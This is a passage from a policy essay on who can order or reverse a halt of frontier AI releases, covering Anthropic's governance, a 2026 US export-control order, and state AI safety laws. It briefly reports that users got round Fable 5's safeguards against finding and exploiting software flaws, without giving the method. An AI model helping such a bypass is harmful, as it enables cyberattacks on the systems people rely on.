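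The longer-term bills are more worrying. Anthropic has promised to buy about $800 billion of computing power, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. Assuming it pays evenly over ten years, the bill would be about $20 billion a quarter, more than its entire revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic made these commitments because it expects to grow quickly. Each one makes a later halt more expensive, and Anthropic makes them long before it knows whether a particular model will be dangerous.

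Anthropic can probably pay for a 90-day halt in 2026, and for a six-month halt of one model. It does less well on the other two parts of Sharma's test, because it is unclear who can impose a halt if the chief executive objects, and nobody outside the company knows what would happen to an executive who released a model without the necessary approvals. Even with enough money to wait, the board might not do so if the decision did not reach it in time.

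### Protection for whom?

Supporters of the founders' special share see it as protection from investors who want quick profits. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the share's purpose was to insulate the company's leaders from outside shareholders. The second hypothetical suggests that it would do so. Such arrangements do not always hurt investors, either. Lichtenberg cites research by finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies with more than one class of shares had beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors may be more willing to give up control when a company looks unusually promising, so the figures do not prove that founder control causes the better results.

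The same share concentrates power, since any four of the seven founders can decide every general vote if they agree, and two of the seven are siblings. Popular AI objects that the founders' judgement on safety and on acceptable uses of Claude may shape the models for years, while customers and shareholders can do little about it. This is a serious objection to relying on the share to protect a decision to stop a release, because the share protects the founders whether they order a stop or refuse one. The share would also make it almost impossible for outside investors to use McGillivray and Smith's remedy of dismissing a leader who breaks a promise.

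The trust is supposed to provide that remedy. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He noted that the founders helped choose the first trustees, which could help preserve the mission but also raises doubts about the trustees' independence. In October 2026 the four trustees were Bernanke, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks suited to good corporate governance rather than AI safety. They could probably tell if a chief executive was misleading them, but judging whether a model needs six more months of work is harder, and they would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside reviewers.

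Character matters more here than in most of the other cases because the trustees have little to gain from a fight. They hold no shares, so they would lose no money by either supporting a halt or staying quiet. Each also needs the other trustees to re-elect them every year. A trustee who wanted to replace a director over one model would need colleagues willing to do the same, and would have to expect the founders to take the dispute to the staff.

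Fried and Reiter favoured the override because it would reassure investors, though it would also weaken the trust. If the override now depends on the founders and staff, it still weakens the trust, but outside investors get little reassurance from it because they cannot use it. The trustees would have to worry about the founders and staff instead of investors, and would have most reason to hold back when they disagree with the chief executive, whom they may need to overrule.

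## The US government in 2026: a stop ordered from outside

On Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from all customers worldwide. The order came from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, rather than from Anthropic's founders or trustees. Nobody with a vote at the company could dismiss or overrule him.

### From a warning to an order

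The two products were versions of the same model. Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that used it to defend their systems. Fable 5, which went on general sale on 9 June, had extra safeguards to block people from using it to find and exploit flaws. A person close to the company said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

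*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reported that two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned the White House that users could get round the safeguards. Amazon, which is an investor in Anthropic, was answering a request from the administration, according to a person familiar with Amazon's discussions. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and others spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. They failed, and Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday.

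Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it did not comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. An unnamed senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the warning (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

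Anthropic replied that the bypass had uncovered only a few minor flaws. It later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, on the one flaw for which Fable 5 had written a demonstration attack. All eight could write the same demonstration, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions. The government says it made its own assessment but has not published it. On the public evidence, this bypass added little to what attackers could already do, though officials may have worried more about what someone would find next.

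### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will get its product. Just Security notes that the department has regularly sent similar private letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

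Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the action unprecedented. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power. The regulation on military intelligence also concerns a short list of countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered foreigners from every country.

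The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's replies. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers do this. If enough replies can reproduce a model's abilities, giving access to the model is not so different from handing over the technology. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but under the export rules, showing that version to a foreigner in the United States is not an export.

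A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order annulled, and the government lifted it a week later. The legal case for the order was weak, but this made little difference while the order lasted, because Anthropic risked prosecution if it ignored Lutnick and turned out to be wrong, and a lawsuit normally takes much longer than the 18 days the order was in force. Delay protected the stop, as it did when the nuclear regulator refused to let Davis-Besse restart.

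### How it ended, and who could have ended it sooner

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. The company trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, rapid notice of serious bypasses, joint research and help with an industry standard. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

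Lutnick could have cancelled the order at any time, because he had signed it and needed no other department's consent. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that such letters do not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). This made the order quick to issue, but it also left no other department in a position to object if Lutnick cancelled it.

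President Trump could have told Lutnick to lift the controls, or dismissed him. In an interview published on 19 June, after meeting Dario Amodei at the G7 summit in France, Trump was asked whether Anthropic was a threat to national security. "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe", he replied, according to the Miami Herald's *White House reassesses perceived Anthropic danger*. The controls on Fable 5 outlasted the concern he had stated publicly by 11 days, because the order stayed in force until somebody signed another letter. Perhaps Trump was content to let officials finish bargaining, or nobody asked him to intervene.

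Congress and the courts could also have ended the order, but more slowly. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what criteria he would use for restoring access and "who in the administration decides" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Lutnick had not published either.

Anthropic still faced the threat of new controls after the first ones ended. In a letter of 30 June, quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman for Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

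### GPT-5.6 and licensing by request

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request, which Sam Altman called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. OpenAI complied with a request, as Sarepta did when it paused shipments of Elevidys, so there was no formal order for a judge to review.

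Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June creating a voluntary framework that let developers show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. According to Lawfare, officials cancelled the signing ceremony for that draft a few hours beforehand, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. The final order includes a clause stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

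In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a de facto licensing system. He had made the case in August in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). He argues that the administration now sets the standards for new models, chooses who sees them first and decides when the public can have them, though no single step created this system, and that every developer knows what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with quite different politics, reached much the same conclusion in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

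A White House official denied this to CNBC, saying the government does not approve releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Kessler's testimony supports Conner. Asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Conner is probably right about the effect, although an ordinary licence comes with published standards and ways to apply and appeal. Officials completed the framework in early August but kept it private. In October Conner still could not tell which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that nothing had changed by early November. Outsiders therefore cannot predict which dangers would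 lead the government to stop a release, or what a company would have to do to resume it.

### A decider the company cannot dismiss

When the decider is a government official, he or she does not answer to the company's investors, managers and staff. They cannot vote the official out, and they cannot avoid the order by leaving for a competitor. OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft in 2023, but if Anthropic's staff had taken Fable 5 to another American company, Lutnick could have written to that company as well.

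The president takes their place as principal. He can dismiss the commerce secretary at will, so K is low in the model of removal costs, and a stop mostly depends on C and h, the costs and benefits as the president sees them. Unlike an investor, he may care little about one company's revenue but a good deal about losing ground to China or about allies whose defences relied on the withdrawn model.

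A company can try to change both estimates. Anthropic's new classifier reduced the danger that officials thought the order was preventing. The company also repaired its relations with the administration. Co-founder Tom Brown spoke several times with Lutnick and Cairncross, and by September Lutnick was calling Anthropic "back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

Lobbying favours whoever has the most at stake individually. Suppose, with invented figures, a halt costs a company $3 billion and lobbying would raise the chance of ending it from 20 to 50 per cent. The company would gain by spending up to $900 million on lobbying. If the halt protects ten million people from an average expected loss of $500 each, it is worth $5 billion to them, but hardly any of them would pay even $50 to defend it. An outside decider avoids pressure from the company's owners but may still hear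 mostly from them.

The main advantage of a government stop is that it can apply to competitors too, so that nobody gains by carrying on. The June order, however, applied only to Anthropic, which made it much like a unilateral pause that somebody else had chosen. OpenAI announced its limited release two weeks later. American controls also did not stop Chinese developers from releasing similar models. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters there was still a "question mark" over how the administration would handle those models in the American market.

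### The Pentagon and Anthropic's limits on use

Earlier in 2026 another part of the same government, the Pentagon, had tried to make Anthropic less cautious. It wanted the company to lift its restrictions on military use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon designated it a "supply-chain risk", which prevented contractors from using its AI in their military work.

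A limit on use is a narrow stop, since it halts some uses and allows the rest. Anthropic was the decider, and the Pentagon could not dismiss its managers or rewrite its policy, but it could make the limits more expensive to keep. The designation threatened Anthropic's military work and its sales to contractors, and OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, as the Center for American Progress notes. Anthropic's refusal to do the work could not stop the Pentagon from going to a competitor.

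The courts have given Anthropic some protection. In August a federal judge struck down the supply-chain designation and ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, Axios reported. In early September Anthropic was still fighting a second Pentagon designation, made under a different statute, in the federal appeals court in Washington. The August ruling came about six months after the dispute began in February, and a company with less money might have given up its limits by then.

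The dispute also makes the June order harder to interpret. An administration that had already punished Anthropic for refusing a demand might have used a safety concern as a pretext. The order's weak legal basis and the similar abilities of models it did not restrict fit that explanation. But the warning came from Amazon, officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, OpenAI also had to limit a release, and the controls ended within three weeks. Conner, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that its action may have been legitimate and that another government might have done the same. If that account is right, the order and its removal both look more like a real safety decision, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from checking.

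### Published frameworks with the force of law

California and New York instead let developers write their own safety rules and punish them for breaking those rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

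These laws turn a published promise into a legal duty, but the developer may still change the promise. Under SB 53, a company that materially alters its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It needs nobody's permission, and the change can take effect immediately. If a framework contained a promise to pause, the company could lawfully delete it when the time came to pause, provided it explained why. Anthropic did much the same in February 2026, when it gave up its general promise to pause and publicly explained its decision. A company can also leave the promise out of the legally required document from the start, as OpenAI did with its rule on halting development.

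The laws protect against a developer quietly breaking its own rules, which a company might otherwise do to avoid the questions that come with amending its framework in public. But the penalties are tiny compared with the cost of a halt. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million of revenue roughly every eight minutes. Managers are more likely to fear a lawsuit that exposes their internal messages or alleges many violations.

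New York's act cannot produce penalties until 2027. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The state alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable. The case may show how courts judge harm after the fact, but not necessarily whether they would hold a developer to a promise to pause. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general is stronger on that point because the company cannot end it alone.

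The federal government may also try to remove the state laws. An executive order directed the Commerce Department to list state AI laws it considered "onerous", and in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block expected the administration to target California's. A president cannot repeal a state statute by order, but he can challenge it in court or ask Congress to override it.

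### Proposals for slowing the work itself

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter leaves open who would order a stop. If governments agreed to one, each could presumably withdraw, and the others would then have less reason to comply.

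The signatures may matter more inside the companies. If many employees want slower development, a chief executive who ordered a halt would be less likely to face a revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023. But signing commits employees to little, especially when a government would have to act first, and the signers may feel differently about a halt that affects only their own employer.

In November 2026, Dario Amodei set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

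Unlike the June order, his proposal covers training, when a dangerous model may already be able to do harm, and would rest on legislation. Anthropic had said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process. A statute can give a developer notice, reasons and a right of appeal. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, it probably cannot stop the president from dismissing the official who blocks the training.

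A fixed wait would be more secure if the law imposed it automatically, since there would be no individual order to cancel. Congress would have to repeal the law, although a president might decline to enforce it. The phrase "much stronger" is the weak point, because somebody has to judge whether a model qualifies. A developer that wanted to avoid the wait could argue that its model was only a modest improvement, or divide one large improvement into several small ones.

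| Arrangement | Who would order a stop | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter | Commerce secretary | The secretary, the president or a court |
| Request, as with GPT-5.6 | The company, at officials' urging | Officials by withdrawing the request, or the company by ignoring it |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer, under its own framework | The developer, by amending the framework |
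| *Pacing the Frontier* | Not settled | Probably each participating government, for its own developers |
| Amodei's power to block training | A federal official | Probably the president, by replacing the official, or a court |
| Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait | The law, once someone finds a model much stronger | Congress, or a president who declined to enforce it |

By Gan's figures, an equally equipped rival six months behind could not catch up during the 90-day wait, even if it ignored the wait itself. But repeated waits would add up. A developer that takes six months to build each model would need nine if it could do nothing useful during each wait, so its progress would slow by a third.

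Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic can afford testing and resident evaluators far more easily than a small company can, and it would help design the standards. If the government relied on Anthropic's staff to explain the company's models, Anthropic might also influence decisions about its own training runs.

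The charge fits the proposed wait less well, because a rule triggered by a much stronger model would mostly delay the leading developers, including Anthropic, and give those behind them time to catch up. Sacks has also used this kind of influence himself. His calls reportedly helped to stop the first signing of the June executive order. The version Trump eventually signed gave the government a third as much time to examine a model before its release as the earlier version did.
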